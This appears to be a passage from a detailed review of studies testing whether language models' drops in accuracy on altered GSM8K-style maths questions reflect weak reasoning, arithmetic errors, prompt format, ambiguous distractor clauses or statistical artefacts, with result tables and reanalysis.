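
The grading program runs the function and checks the number it returns, so the model sets up the calculation and Python carries it out. If the drop comes from arithmetic mistakes, it should disappear. The fourth prompt combines code with the headings, written as comments:

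```
def solution():
    # given:
    leah = 32    # Leah's chocolates
    sister = 42  # her sister's chocolates
    eaten = 35   # chocolates eaten
    # to find: chocolates left
    # solution:
    total = leah + sister
    return total - eaten
```

The code prompts don't completely isolate arithmetic. Even the plain one makes the model name every quantity, which could help it keep track of the numbers in much the same way as the list of givens.

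### The drop under each prompt

Each table cell shows a model's accuracy on the original questions and on the variants, with the change in brackets. An asterisk marks a change that was significant in the bootstrap, before correcting for the number of tests.

| Model | Standard | Reworded | Headings | Code | Code with headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 / 39.7 (−20.3)* | 45 / 37.0 (−8.0)* | 63 / 46.0 (−17.0)* | 63 / 66.6 (+3.6) | 66 / 63.8 (−2.2) |
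| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 / 79.4 (−7.6)* | 73 / 72.8 (−0.2) | 77 / 76.2 (−0.8) | 81 / 76.6 (−4.4)* | 83 / 80.1 (−2.9) |
| Gemma-2b | 19 / 12.0 (−7.0)* | 21 / 10.9 (−10.1)* | 12 / 14.5 (+2.5) | 14 / 13.4 (−0.6) | 16 / 13.4 (−2.6) |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69 / 61.1 (−7.9)* | 67 / 61.5 (−5.5) | 72 / 71.2 (−0.8) | 68 / 65.8 (−2.2) | 68 / 67.9 (−0.1) |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82 / 75.1 (−6.9)* | 73 / 68.7 (−4.3) | 78 / 77.7 (−0.3) | 75 / 78.9 (+3.9) | 78 / 79.6 (+1.6) |
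| Llama-3-8B | 55 / 47.4 (−7.6)* | 21 / 16.6 (−4.4) | 16 / 13.2 (−2.8) | 48 / 55.1 (+7.1) | 49 / 49.9 (+0.9) |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31 / 22.8 (−8.2)* | 24 / 24.6 (+0.6) | 29 / 28.3 (−0.7) | 47 / 40.6 (−6.4) | 43 / 40.6 (−2.4) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36 / 27.5 (−8.5)* | 26 / 25.7 (−0.3) | 35 / 29.2 (−5.8) | 41 / 43.4 (+2.4) | 47 / 44.1 (−2.9) |
| Average | 54.9 / 45.6 (−9.2) | 43.8 / 39.7 (−4.0) | 47.8 / 44.5 (−3.2) | 54.6 / 55.1 (+0.4) | 56.3 / 54.9 (−1.3) |

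The new prompts produced 32 results, four of which were significant drops. Two of these, Gemma-2b's under the reworded prompt and Phi-2's under the headings prompt, remain significant after the Holm-Bonferroni correction.

A drop can shrink because a model does better on the variants or because it does worse on the originals, and only the first suggests that the prompt fixed something. Phi-3.5-mini's drop nearly disappeared under the reworded prompt because its score on the originals fell from 87% to 73%. Its score on the variants also fell, by almost 7 points.

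The averages for the reworded prompt follow the same pattern. Compared with the standard prompt, the models lost 11 points on the originals and 6 on the variants. Llama-3-8B, which mostly stopped answering, accounts for part of the loss, but the other seven models still lost 8 points on the originals and 2 on the variants. With the headings prompt, these seven lost between 2 and 3 points on the originals and gained between 3 and 4 on the variants.

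With the code prompts, by contrast, accuracy on the originals barely changed, while accuracy on the variants rose by more than 9 points on average. This is the experiment's best evidence that arithmetic contributes to the drop, and it suggests a larger role than the correction for number load did. It is not conclusive, because writing code changes more than whether the model does the arithmetic itself.

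### Losing significance is not the same as losing the drop

Długosz and colleagues judged each prompt by whether the drop was still statistically significant. By that standard, a prompt can appear to make a difference when the size of the drop has hardly changed. Gemma-7b-it has an odds ratio of 0.50 under both the standard prompt and the code prompt, but its p-value rose from 0.043 to 0.066, so the drop counts as having vanished. For Gemma-2-9b, the odds ratio rose only from 0.43 to 0.50 under the reworded prompt.

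Two other results under the code prompt were close to the threshold for significance. Phi-3.5-mini did worse on the variants, with a p-value of 0.0495, and Llama-3-8B did better on them, with a p-value that rounds to 0.050. Only the first counts as significant, although the evidence is about equally strong in both cases.

To show that a prompt changes the drop, one has to test the change itself. A single regression for each language model could do this:

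Correct ~ Variant × Prompt + (1|Id).

The multiplication sign allows the variant effect to differ between prompts, and the regression estimates that difference with a confidence interval. Fitting the regression requires only the re-run's answers, preferably with the same resampling of templates as before.

The standard error of one model's drop is about 3 points. If the errors under two prompts were independent, the change in the drop would have a standard error of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so a change would have to exceed about 8 points to be significant. Ten of the 32 changes do, seven of them under the code prompts. This rough count may be too low, because all the prompts use the same questions, which probably makes the true standard error smaller.

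### Choosing models for their large drops

The experiment used these eight models because their drops had been significant, and drops selected for significance are partly due to chance. The group's average drop should therefore shrink on a second test even if the prompt makes no difference.

The 20 models in the re-run had an average drop of 5.3 points. In the extreme case where all 20 had the same true drop and the eight differed only by luck, the average drop of those eight would shrink from 9.2 to about 5.3 points under new prompts. It would shrink less if some models really do have larger drops, and also because the new prompts reuse the same 100 original questions, so changing the prompt removes only the luck specific to one prompt.

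An average over eight related models may well be off by 2 points, so selection could explain much of the decline from 5.3 points to 4.0 and 3.2. It is a poor explanation for the results with code, which are 4 to 6 points below 5.3.

Running the other 12 models under the new prompts would have provided a comparison group. There is a hint of the result from one of them, Gemma-2-2b, which was on the team's earlier list of significant models because of a failed fit, not an unusually large drop. While investigating that failure, the team published estimates of the model's variant effect under all five prompts. The odds ratios range from 0.64 to 0.79, with 0.73 under the standard prompt, so changing the prompt didn't make much difference. This is only one imprecisely measured model, so the result isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to test the other 11.

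### Phi-2 and arithmetic

Długosz and colleagues proposed explanations for five of the eight models. They suggested that Phi-2 has trouble calculating with larger numbers, while its ability to set up a problem is mostly intact.

The scores support at least the first half of this. Listing the givens left Phi-2 with a drop of 17 points, so keeping track of the numbers doesn't seem to be its main problem. When Python did the arithmetic, Phi-2's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 66.6% on the variants but by only 3 points on the originals. The difference between prompts is also too large to be chance. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.13 to 0.39 under the standard prompt and from 0.82 to 3.12 under the code prompt.

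Phi-2's empty responses, which raised a doubt earlier, can't fully explain its drop. They occurred only under the standard prompt, but the drop was almost as large under the headings prompt.

It is unclear why weak arithmetic should hurt so much more on the variants. Their numbers are larger, but number load accounts for only about a fifth of Phi-2's variant effect. Number load may be too crude a measure. Phi-2 may also have memorized some of the original solutions, so that it needs its own unreliable arithmetic only for the variants. In that case, using Python for the calculations would close the gap too, so the experiment links the drop to calculation but doesn't rule out contamination.

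### Gemma-2b and keeping track of numbers

Gemma-2b dropped 10.1 points under the reworded prompt and gained 2.5 points under the headings prompt. The team concluded that, with the headings, the model no longer had to keep track of which value belongs to which object, a task it has difficulty with.

The contrast between the two prompts is probably real, since the confidence intervals of the odds ratios don't overlap. The explanation that headings help the model track numbers is less convincing, because that help should have raised scores on both the variants and the originals. When the prompt with headings replaced the reworded one, Gemma-2b's score rose by 3.6 points on the variants but fell from 21% to 12% on the 100 originals. Most of the gap closed because the model solved fewer originals.

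Listing the givens also doesn't guarantee that a model will use them properly. In one question, 29 engineers and 15 artists attend a conference, a quarter of all the people leave, and 27 engineers stay. Of the 33 people who remain, 6 are artists. Llama-3-8B-Instruct labelled the numbers correctly and worked out that 11 people had left. It then subtracted the 27 remaining engineers from those 11, gave the result as 16, calculated that −1 artists remained, and said the question must contain an error.

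### Gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and learnt patterns

These two models had significant drops only under the standard prompt, and the team found that number load mattered less for them than for most of the others. The team had no other explanation for the drops, so it attributed them to patterns learnt from training data.

This is an argument by elimination, and the table suggests that Gemma-2-9b may instead have been losing track of the numbers. The reworded prompt, which was meant to test for dependence on familiar wording, hardly changed its scores. The headings prompt raised its accuracy by 10 points on the variants and by 3 on the originals, as one would expect from a model with that problem. This explanation fits Gemma-2-9b better than Gemma-2b.

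Mathstral is a better candidate for a model that relies on learnt patterns. Its accuracy on the originals fell by 4 to 9 points under every new prompt, while its accuracy on the variants rose under three of the four. The standard prompt may have been helping it recall familiar solutions, or its 82% on the originals may have been lucky. Both models were also sensitive to large numbers, as number load significantly lowered their accuracy under the reworded prompt.

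The team did not individually explain the drops for Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Gemma-7b-it contrasts with Phi-2. Using code raised Gemma's accuracy by 16 points on the originals and 18 on the variants, but most of its drop remained. Arithmetic errors had probably lowered its accuracy a lot, but by about the same amount on both sets.

### Llama-3-8B and empty answers

Llama-3-8B scored 55% on the originals, 21% under the reworded prompt and 16% under the headings prompt. Many of its responses were empty, with more under the headings prompt than under the reworded one. The team compared this to dual-task interference in psychology, in which people do worse when they attempt two tasks at once. On this account, the model could not solve a problem and follow an unfamiliar format at the same time, and failed at both.

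The code prompts are hard to reconcile with this. They require a valid Python function with three sections of comments, which is at least as strict a format as a list under headings, and Llama-3-8B scored 49% with them.

Another possible explanation for Llama-3-8B's empty responses is how the prompts end. The standard prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", and the code prompts end with the first line of the function, so the model only has to continue the text. The reworded and headings prompts end with a bare "A:", and Llama-3-8B, as a base model, may have continued with blank space or the next question. This can't fully explain empty responses in general, because the other base models handled the same ending and Phi-2's trouble occurred under the standard prompt. Ending the headings prompt with "Given:" would be an easy way to test the explanation for Llama-3-8B.

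The smaller drops under these two prompts don't show whether Llama-3-8B depends on memory, because its accuracy can't fall far when it solves only 16% of the originals. Its odds ratio, which is less affected by low starting accuracy, rose from 0.49 to 0.56 under the reworded prompt and to 0.67 under the headings prompt, but both intervals are wide and include 0.49.

### Code that failed to run

Under the code prompts, a function that crashed counted as a wrong answer, even if the idea behind it was sound. Common causes were invalid syntax, undefined variables and functions that returned nothing. One of Gemma-2b's functions used longer and longer variable names and ended in a string of zeros so long that Python could not handle the number.

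Długosz and colleagues repeated the analysis without such failures. The share of answers to the variants that this removed ranged from 0.5% for Phi-3.5-mini to 9.5% for Gemma-2b under the plain code prompt. Two conclusions changed, both under that prompt. Phi-3.5-mini's drop went from 4.4 to 4.2 points and was no longer significant. Llama-3-8B's gain went from 7.1 to 8.5 points and became significant, with a p-value of 0.017.

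After this correction, the only significant result under either code prompt is that Llama-3-8B did better on the variants. Bad luck on the 100 originals is a more likely cause than better reasoning about unfamiliar questions. The correction also has a weakness, because functions may crash more often on difficult questions, and excluding those crashes would then make the remaining questions easier.

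### How much prompts move maths scores in general

Długosz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate reliance on learnt patterns from extreme sensitivity to format, and suggested testing much smaller changes to the prompt. They also noted that a model may do well with a format simply because it saw that format more often in training. Confirming any of their explanations, they said, would require looking at the model's internal workings. Their results may not carry over to larger or newer models.

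In their data, accuracy on the variants depended heavily on prompt format. The gap between a model's best and worst prompt was 3.6 points for Gemma-2b, 7 for Phi-3.5-mini, 10 to 11 for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, 18 for Gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, 30 for Phi-2 and 42 for Llama-3-8B. For every model except Gemma-2b, this gap was larger than the disputed average drop of 5.3 points.

Small changes in wording usually have much smaller effects. In *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026), a diffusion model scored between 76.4% and 77.3% on GSM8K under eight similar prompts. Diffusion models fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, so the result may not carry over to the models here. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much 29 open-weight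 models gained on GSM8K from writing out their steps. These included the same versions of Gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 as in the re-run. Rewording "Let's think step by step" changed which model gained more in only about 2% of pairs.

Whether the models wrote any steps mattered far more. Their median accuracy was 91.9% when the prompt asked for steps and 27.9% when it asked for the answer alone. Rewording the request for a bare answer also had a noticeable effect, because some wordings led more models to write out their working anyway. A prompt can therefore change a maths score a lot if it changes what the model writes before its answer, as the headings and code prompts do, but changing only the phrasing tends to have little effect.

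Some reported sensitivity to prompts comes from faulty grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 differently worded prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under a standard automatic scoring method. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. On MATH, a set of competition problems where the automatic grader could recognise equivalent answers, scores were stable under both methods.

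Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found such a fault in their own work. Five small open-weight models seemed to fall from 71–90% to 10–20% on ARC-Challenge when the prompt asked for reasoning. The main cause was a grading rule that looked for the answer at the start of the response or of its last line. Grading is unlikely to explain as much of the re-run's results. Ariel and colleagues found that strict and lenient grading of step-by-step answers on GSM8K gave medians only 0.2 points apart, and Llama-3-8B's empty responses contained no answer for a grader to miss.

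The average can stay stable even when results on many individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH problems under all 12 prompts. For 68% of the problems, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 32%, the outcome depended on the prompt. Such changes cancel out less over the 100 originals than over the 5,000 variants. On a competition test with only 30 questions, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that moving an open-weight model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points.

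A prompt can change both scores equally and leave the drop between them unchanged. *GSM-SEM* (2026) includes a small test of whether the drop itself depends on the prompt, using nine models that were not selected for their drops. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the models averaged 89.6% on the originals and 87.1% on the variants. With no examples, they averaged 89.9% and 86.2%. The drop was 2.5 points with the examples and 3.6 without them, so removing the familiar examples did not eliminate it.

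## Testing the claims about added and irrelevant clauses

Długosz and colleagues left the longer questions and the irrelevant clauses out of their re-run, so the evidence on both comes from the 2024 scores and from later tests that used different questions. Most models get worse as questions get longer, though the strongest model in the 2024 study did not, and part of the decline is expected because longer questions have more steps to get wrong. The drop from irrelevant clauses is far too large to be chance. It is weaker evidence of poor reasoning if some of the clauses were actually relevant, which is hard to check because Apple never released those questions.

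### Scores as clauses are added

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported these average accuracies, in percent, on the four versions of the questions, shown here for seven of the 25 models:

| Model | One clause fewer | Ordinary variants | One clause more | Two clauses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.5 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 90.2 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
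| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

The paper's main text calls the downward trend "very consistent across all models". That is true of the open-weight models it plots, but o1-preview did slightly better with two added clauses than with none, as an appendix acknowledges. GPT-4o and o1-mini lost about a point or less with one added clause and 5 to 7 points with two. If a steep decline is evidence that a model can't reason, then the lack of one should be some evidence that o1-preview can, and the paper's conclusion about "current" models doesn't account for that.

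### Why the scores spread out

Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported that scores vary more from set to set as questions get harder, and took this as a sign that pattern-matching was becoming more difficult. Ivanova and colleagues had a duller explanation. Their coin-toss formula gives a score on *N* questions, each answered correctly with probability *p*, a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*.

With 100 questions, the standard deviation of a model's score is 2.2 points at 95% accuracy, 4 points at 80% and 5 points at 50%. Scores will therefore vary more as a model's accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%, whatever the cause of its mistakes.

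Unlike the Apple team's account, the formula also predicts that once accuracy is below one half, a further fall should make the scores less scattered. The 2024 results fit this prediction. Between one added clause and two, the standard deviation shrank for 13 of the 25 models, all of which scored below 36% on the hardest version. It grew for the other 12, of which 11 scored above 37% on the hardest version and one, Gemma-2b-it, scored 1.5% on both versions. So the spread mostly follows from the accuracy and adds little separate evidence.

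The formula does not fit perfectly. Phi-3.5-mini's standard deviation on the hardest version was 6.3 points, but with 100 independent questions it should be at most about 5. Smaller sets would explain the excess, since the maximum with 50 questions is 7.1 points. Some sets may have been smaller because their templates had no sensible place for two more clauses, but the paper reports 100 questions per set for every version.

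### More steps, more chances to go wrong

A longer question would lower accuracy even if each step were no harder. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets all *k* steps right with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>.

Take the 60-minute phone call, which costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that. The solution has four steps:

10 × 0.60 = 6

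60 − 10 = 50

50 × 0.50 = 25

6 + 25 = 31.

Without the price cut, the problem takes only one step, 60 × 0.60 = 36. With a second cut to $0.30 after 25 minutes, it takes seven steps and the call costs $24. The 25% discount on bills over $10 adds two more steps and lowers the cost to $18. The number of steps therefore rises from one to four, seven and nine as clauses are added, much faster than one step per clause.

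Phi-3.5-mini solved 82.1% of the ordinary variants. If four steps were typical, its chance of getting one step right would be 0.821<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 95.2%. Keeping that rate fixed gives these predictions:

| Version | Steps in the phone question | Predicted accuracy (%) | Actual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer | 1 | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary variants | 4 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| One clause more | 7 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
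| Two clauses more | 9 | 64.2 | 44.8 |

By this count of steps, a constant error rate per step accounts for about two thirds of the drop from one added clause and half of the drop from two. But the phone question may not be typical. If each clause added only one step, the constant rate would account for drops of about 4 and 8 points, while the actual drops were 17 and 37.

Either way, accuracy falls faster than this simple model predicts, as the Apple team said. But that doesn't show that the language models weren't reasoning, because a discount that applies only above a threshold is a harder step than an addition, and a pupil who understood the mathematics would probably make more mistakes on it too.

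Arithmetic errors add up in the same way. The share of correct equations in Gemma2-9b-it's responses fell only from 98.3% on the ordinary variants to 97.1% with two added clauses. But at 98.3%, four equations would all be correct 93% of the time, while at 97.1%, nine would all be correct 77% of the time. If the phone question's step counts were typical, arithmetic would explain about 17 of the 37 points that Gemma lost. When the Apple team argued that arithmetic was an unlikely cause, it did not account for how many more calculations the longer questions need.

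Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to teach models to answer the longer questions. Worked examples with one added clause did not help models on questions with two. Training Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one added clause, generated from 50 templates, made it slightly better at such questions but worse at those with two. The team inferred that more training data would not improve reasoning. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model and 50 templates, especially as the team also suggested that better training might explain o1-preview's results.

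### How much the irrelevant clauses cost

The irrelevant clauses had much larger effects. The team added them to the GSM-Symbolic templates, so the ordinary variants are a fairer baseline than the full GSM8K test used in the paper's chart. The last column shows how many of its correct answers each model lost, net of any it gained.

| Model | Ordinary variants (%) | With an irrelevant clause (%) | Drop (points) | Correct answers lost |
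|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 41.4 | 11.2 | 30.2 | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 | 75% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 34% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 17% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues remarked that newer models declined more than older ones. Newer models often did lose more percentage points, but mostly because the older models started with lower accuracy. Phi-2 and the newer Phi-3-mini both lost about three quarters of their correct answers. The OpenAI models lost a far smaller share, so the effect does shrink as models get stronger.

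The statistical disputes about the ordinary variants matter little here, because a drop of 30 to 60 points would remain significant under any of the corrections that erased most of the significant results on those variants. Ivanova and colleagues repeated their tests and found a significant drop for every model and for both of their groups of seven. They called these the paper's most interesting results for the debate about reasoning and pattern-matching.

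### Worked examples that did not help

The Apple team tried to fix the problem by changing the eight worked examples in the prompt. In one experiment, all eight were solved variants of the question the model was about to get, but without the irrelevant clause, so the model only had to copy the steps with new numbers. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 improved by no more than a standard deviation, though some models that were weaker on the ordinary questions did much better.

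This set-up arguably makes the extra information look relevant, although the team thought it made clear that the information was irrelevant. After eight versions of a question without a remark about small kiwis, a reader might well suppose that the remark in the ninth is meant to change the answer.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Its eight examples came from other templates, and each included an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. A model that was only unsure what the questioner wanted should have learnt from these examples to ignore such clauses. Llama-3-8B's score stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly. This is the paper's best evidence that the mistakes aren't just reasonable guesses about an unclear question, but it comes from two small models, which may be bad at learning a convention from examples.

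Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that the failure is also hard to explain with the pattern-matching theory, because eight solved copies of a question are an ideal pattern to match. They suggested telling the models that "not all information might be relevant". The Apple paper does not report such a test. A large improvement would suggest that the models had misjudged the purpose of the clause and could solve the problem once told that some information might be irrelevant.

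Irrelevant numbers in worked examples do not seem to harm larger models much. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-2 models received 16 worked examples, with irrelevant numbers added to between a quarter and all of them. On the more complex problems, only the smallest model, with seven billion parameters, clearly got worse.

### Wrong answers and ambiguous questions

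People rarely mention a fact in conversation for no reason, and most numbers in school problems are meant to be used. Someone who says that five kiwis were smaller than average might want them left out of the count. If enough of the added clauses can be read this way, the test penalises models for a sensible interpretation.

The Apple paper prints three examples in full, and this objection applies to some more than others. In the clearest one, Liam buys 24 erasers that now cost $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is 162 + 110 + 19 = $291. The response from OpenAI's o1-preview explicitly calculates last year's prices, and does so correctly, but gives their total, $261.90, as the amount to pay now. The question is odd but has only one reasonable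 answer, and the model's working contradicts its conclusion.

The clause in the kiwi question is misleading, but the text still determines the answer. Small kiwis are kiwis, so subtracting the five small ones is a mistake, though an understandable one.

The last example is harder to judge. Sourdough loaves cost $9 and muffins $3, and somebody buys ten of each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the buyer plans to give away three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is 90 − 30 = $60, since giving items away doesn't change what they cost. Both o1-mini and o1-preview subtracted the donated items first and answered 63 − 24 = $39. That is wrong if the question is taken literally, but the condition is part of the question itself, and a person might assume that it was meant to matter.

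Three examples are too few to show how common each kind of clause is, and nobody outside Apple can count them. The scores do put a rough limit on how many clauses were ambiguous. On the same questions, o1-preview gave the intended answer 77.4% of the time and Phi-3-mini 18.0%. If most of the clauses had been so ambiguous that a good solver would act on them, o1-preview could hardly have scored that high. Ambiguity could explain much of o1-preview's 15-point drop, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the 63-point drop of Phi-3-mini, which solved four fifths of the questions without the clause.

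### A re-test with audited clauses

Benjamin Sturgeon tested the ambiguity objection in 2026 and published the questions on Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from every template, using the three published examples as a guide. This gave 945 usable questions. Another model, GPT-5.5, then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and only 117 received the first label.

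Sturgeon tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the standard prompt. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the Apple study on the unaudited questions, but by 0 to 2 points on the 117 audited questions, where none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. Sturgeon concluded that it was reasonable for the models to use information that might have been important.

Some of the rejected clauses support this conclusion. In one, officials reviewed three of Qasim's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers, not three-pointers. That changes his points total, so the answer key was wrong and the correct answer was the one that took the clause into account. The clauses that passed included a bulk discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a question about fewer than 50, and a statement that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls.

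Other rejected clauses look irrelevant, such as one about an item being on sale for €12 last month and one about last season's bags holding 8 kilograms. Neither affects a question about the present, and both closely resemble the inflation clause that o1-preview got wrong. This points to the audit's main weakness, which is that a language model carried it out. A model that tends to use last month's price will also tend to label that price as possibly relevant. The audit may therefore have removed the difficult clauses along with the ambiguous ones, which would make the test easier and the drop smaller regardless of why models fail.

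Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.32. If kappa was calculated on the decision to keep or reject, these figures imply that Opus kept almost nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, so the models differed mainly in how strict they were. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either set of labels, which makes the result more credible, though both models could have made the same errors.

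A sample of 117 is large enough to rule out a drop of 30 points, but not a small drop. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 117), or about 2 points, so the test would reliably detect only drops of at least 5 or 6 points. With the roughly 340 clauses that Opus kept, the smallest drop it would reliably detect is a little over 3 points. Both estimates are slightly optimistic because several questions can share a template.

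For GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, the re-test seriously challenges the Apple team's interpretation. But Sturgeon did not test open-weight models, which had the largest drops in 2024.

### Irrelevant clauses and open-weight models

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) comes closest to repeating Apple's test on open-weight models. Qu and Gomes also had to rebuild the questions because Apple had not released them. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that was tempting but irrelevant to the answer. A program then filled in the names and numbers, and the team checked a random sample of the finished questions by hand.

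They also built a control that neither Apple nor Sturgeon had. For every irrelevant clause, they wrote a neutral one that used the same number only to describe something, and they matched the two questions in length. When it wrote out its steps, Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.2 points with the neutral clauses and roughly twice that with the original ones. The neutral clauses give a model no good reason to calculate anything, so ambiguity is a poor explanation for about half of the drop. The other half comes from the meaning of the original clauses, which the model could be using by mistake or because it takes them as a hint about what to calculate.

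The total drop of about 10 points is small compared with the 2024 drops, although Llama-3.3-70B is also much larger than any open-weight model in that study. Its failures were concentrated in certain questions. The team found 720 wrong answers in which the model had used the clause's number, all from 37 templates. Every variant of a template shares the same clause, so a few clauses that are ambiguous or very tempting to use could cause many of the errors.

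Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *DAGGER*, tested smaller open-weight models on problems in Bangla. They added an average of 2.7 irrelevant facts to each problem, had GPT-4.1 check that the answer was unchanged, and then had a native speaker with mathematical training check again. The result was 3,685 altered problems from two existing tests. MGSM consists of translated GSM8K questions, and MSVAMP has simpler ones. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the additions for five of the seven models:

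| Model | MGSM | MSVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4 → 13.7 | 53.7 → 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.8 → 26.3 | 60.7 → 28.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 → 54.3 | 72.3 → 48.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 82.8 → 62.9 | 78.2 → 63.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 88.0 → 70.5 | 81.1 → 66.9 |

The two Qwen 3 models, which reason at length before they answer, lost 14 to 20 points, less than most of the others. These results count against ambiguity as a full explanation, because the facts that caused the most errors were clearly irrelevant ones about the same kind of object belonging to someone else. Facts about extra properties of the objects, or about events that were planned and then cancelled, caused fewer errors. However, the models are weaker in Bangla than in English, and each problem had more distractions than the single clause Apple added, so the size of the drops may not carry over.

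The same study includes an experiment close to the one Ivanova and colleagues proposed. Al Nazi and colleagues asked for a list of every quantity, each marked as needed or as a distractor, instead of written steps. A program then calculated the answer from the list. With no extra training, this raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the altered MSVAMP problems from 48.7% to 61.1%, while its accuracy on the unaltered ones rose by only 2 points. On MGSM, the new format lowered both scores. The MSVAMP result suggests that some of the mistakes happen because models don't separate relevant numbers from irrelevant ones by default, and that they can often do so when a prompt requires it.

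Distractions also reduce the accuracy of larger open-weight models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both lost about 20% of their accuracy when a problem had two handwritten distractions. This estimate is imprecise because the test used only 60 problems.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes the ambiguity by using more artificial problems, generated from a network of linked quantities such as the numbers of shops on different campuses. A program can identify the quantities the answer depends on, so the rest are known to be irrelevant. The team tested six models, including three from the Llama family, with 1 to 15 irrelevant facts per problem, using 100 problems for each combination of length and number of irrelevant facts. All six did worse as the number of irrelevant facts increased.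 On five-step problems, the share of GPT-4.1's solutions with every step correct fell from 26% to 2%.

Those figures are not comparable with Apple's. The problems use an unusual arithmetic in which 4 × 4 equals 1, because only the remainder after division by 5 counts, and a single bad step fails the whole solution. Accuracy on final answers alone stayed relatively high. The more useful result comes from training. Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B on problems of up to 15 steps, with and without irrelevant facts, and then tested them on new problems of the same lengths:

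| Training problems | Test without irrelevant facts (%) | Test with irrelevant facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant facts | 82.0 | 35.9 |
| Many irrelevant facts | 82.3 | 78.0 |

Training a model with only a billion parameters on problems containing irrelevant clauses cut the gap from 46 points to 4. This result supports Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that models convert every statement into an operation because the problems they were trained on contained only necessary information. It does not support their further claim that fine-tuning can't easily mitigate the problem. They based that claim on the longer questions, not on training with irrelevant clauses. The same generator produced the distractions for training and testing, so the model may have learnt to ignore only this kind.

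### Where the error arises inside a model

Qu and Gomes also looked for where in Llama-3.3-70B's processing an irrelevant clause leads to a wrong answer. The model passes text through 80 successive layers. They took pairs of questions in which the model answered the version with the neutral clause correctly and the version with the tempting clause incorrectly. At a chosen layer, they replaced the model's internal representation of the tempting version with that of the neutral version, then let the model continue.

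The swap fully restored the model's confidence in the right answer up to layer 22, but had almost no effect by layer 36. In separate experiments, the team had found that these same layers determine which operations a problem needs, before the model attaches particular numbers to those operations at layer 40. An irrelevant clause therefore seems to make the model select the wrong operations, rather than misread the numbers or make arithmetic errors.

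The team then doubled the output of 134 components in these layers that were counteracting the distracting clause. This corrected 51% of the wrong answers. Doubling the output of a similar number of randomly chosen components elsewhere corrected 19%. The 19% result suggests that many of the mistakes were marginal enough for almost any disturbance to reverse them.

Ivanova and colleagues count choosing the wrong operations as a reasoning error, unlike a slip in arithmetic. Qu and Gomes see these errors as a local fault in an otherwise orderly process, not a general failure to reason. Their experiments can't show whether the questions are ambiguous, because a model that took the added clause as a deliberate hint would also choose different operations. Giving the same questions to careful adults could help. If they nearly always ignored the clause, a model that used it would be making a mistake,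 but if they often disagreed, the problem would be the question's ambiguity.

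## Evidence from other altered question sets and newer open-weight models

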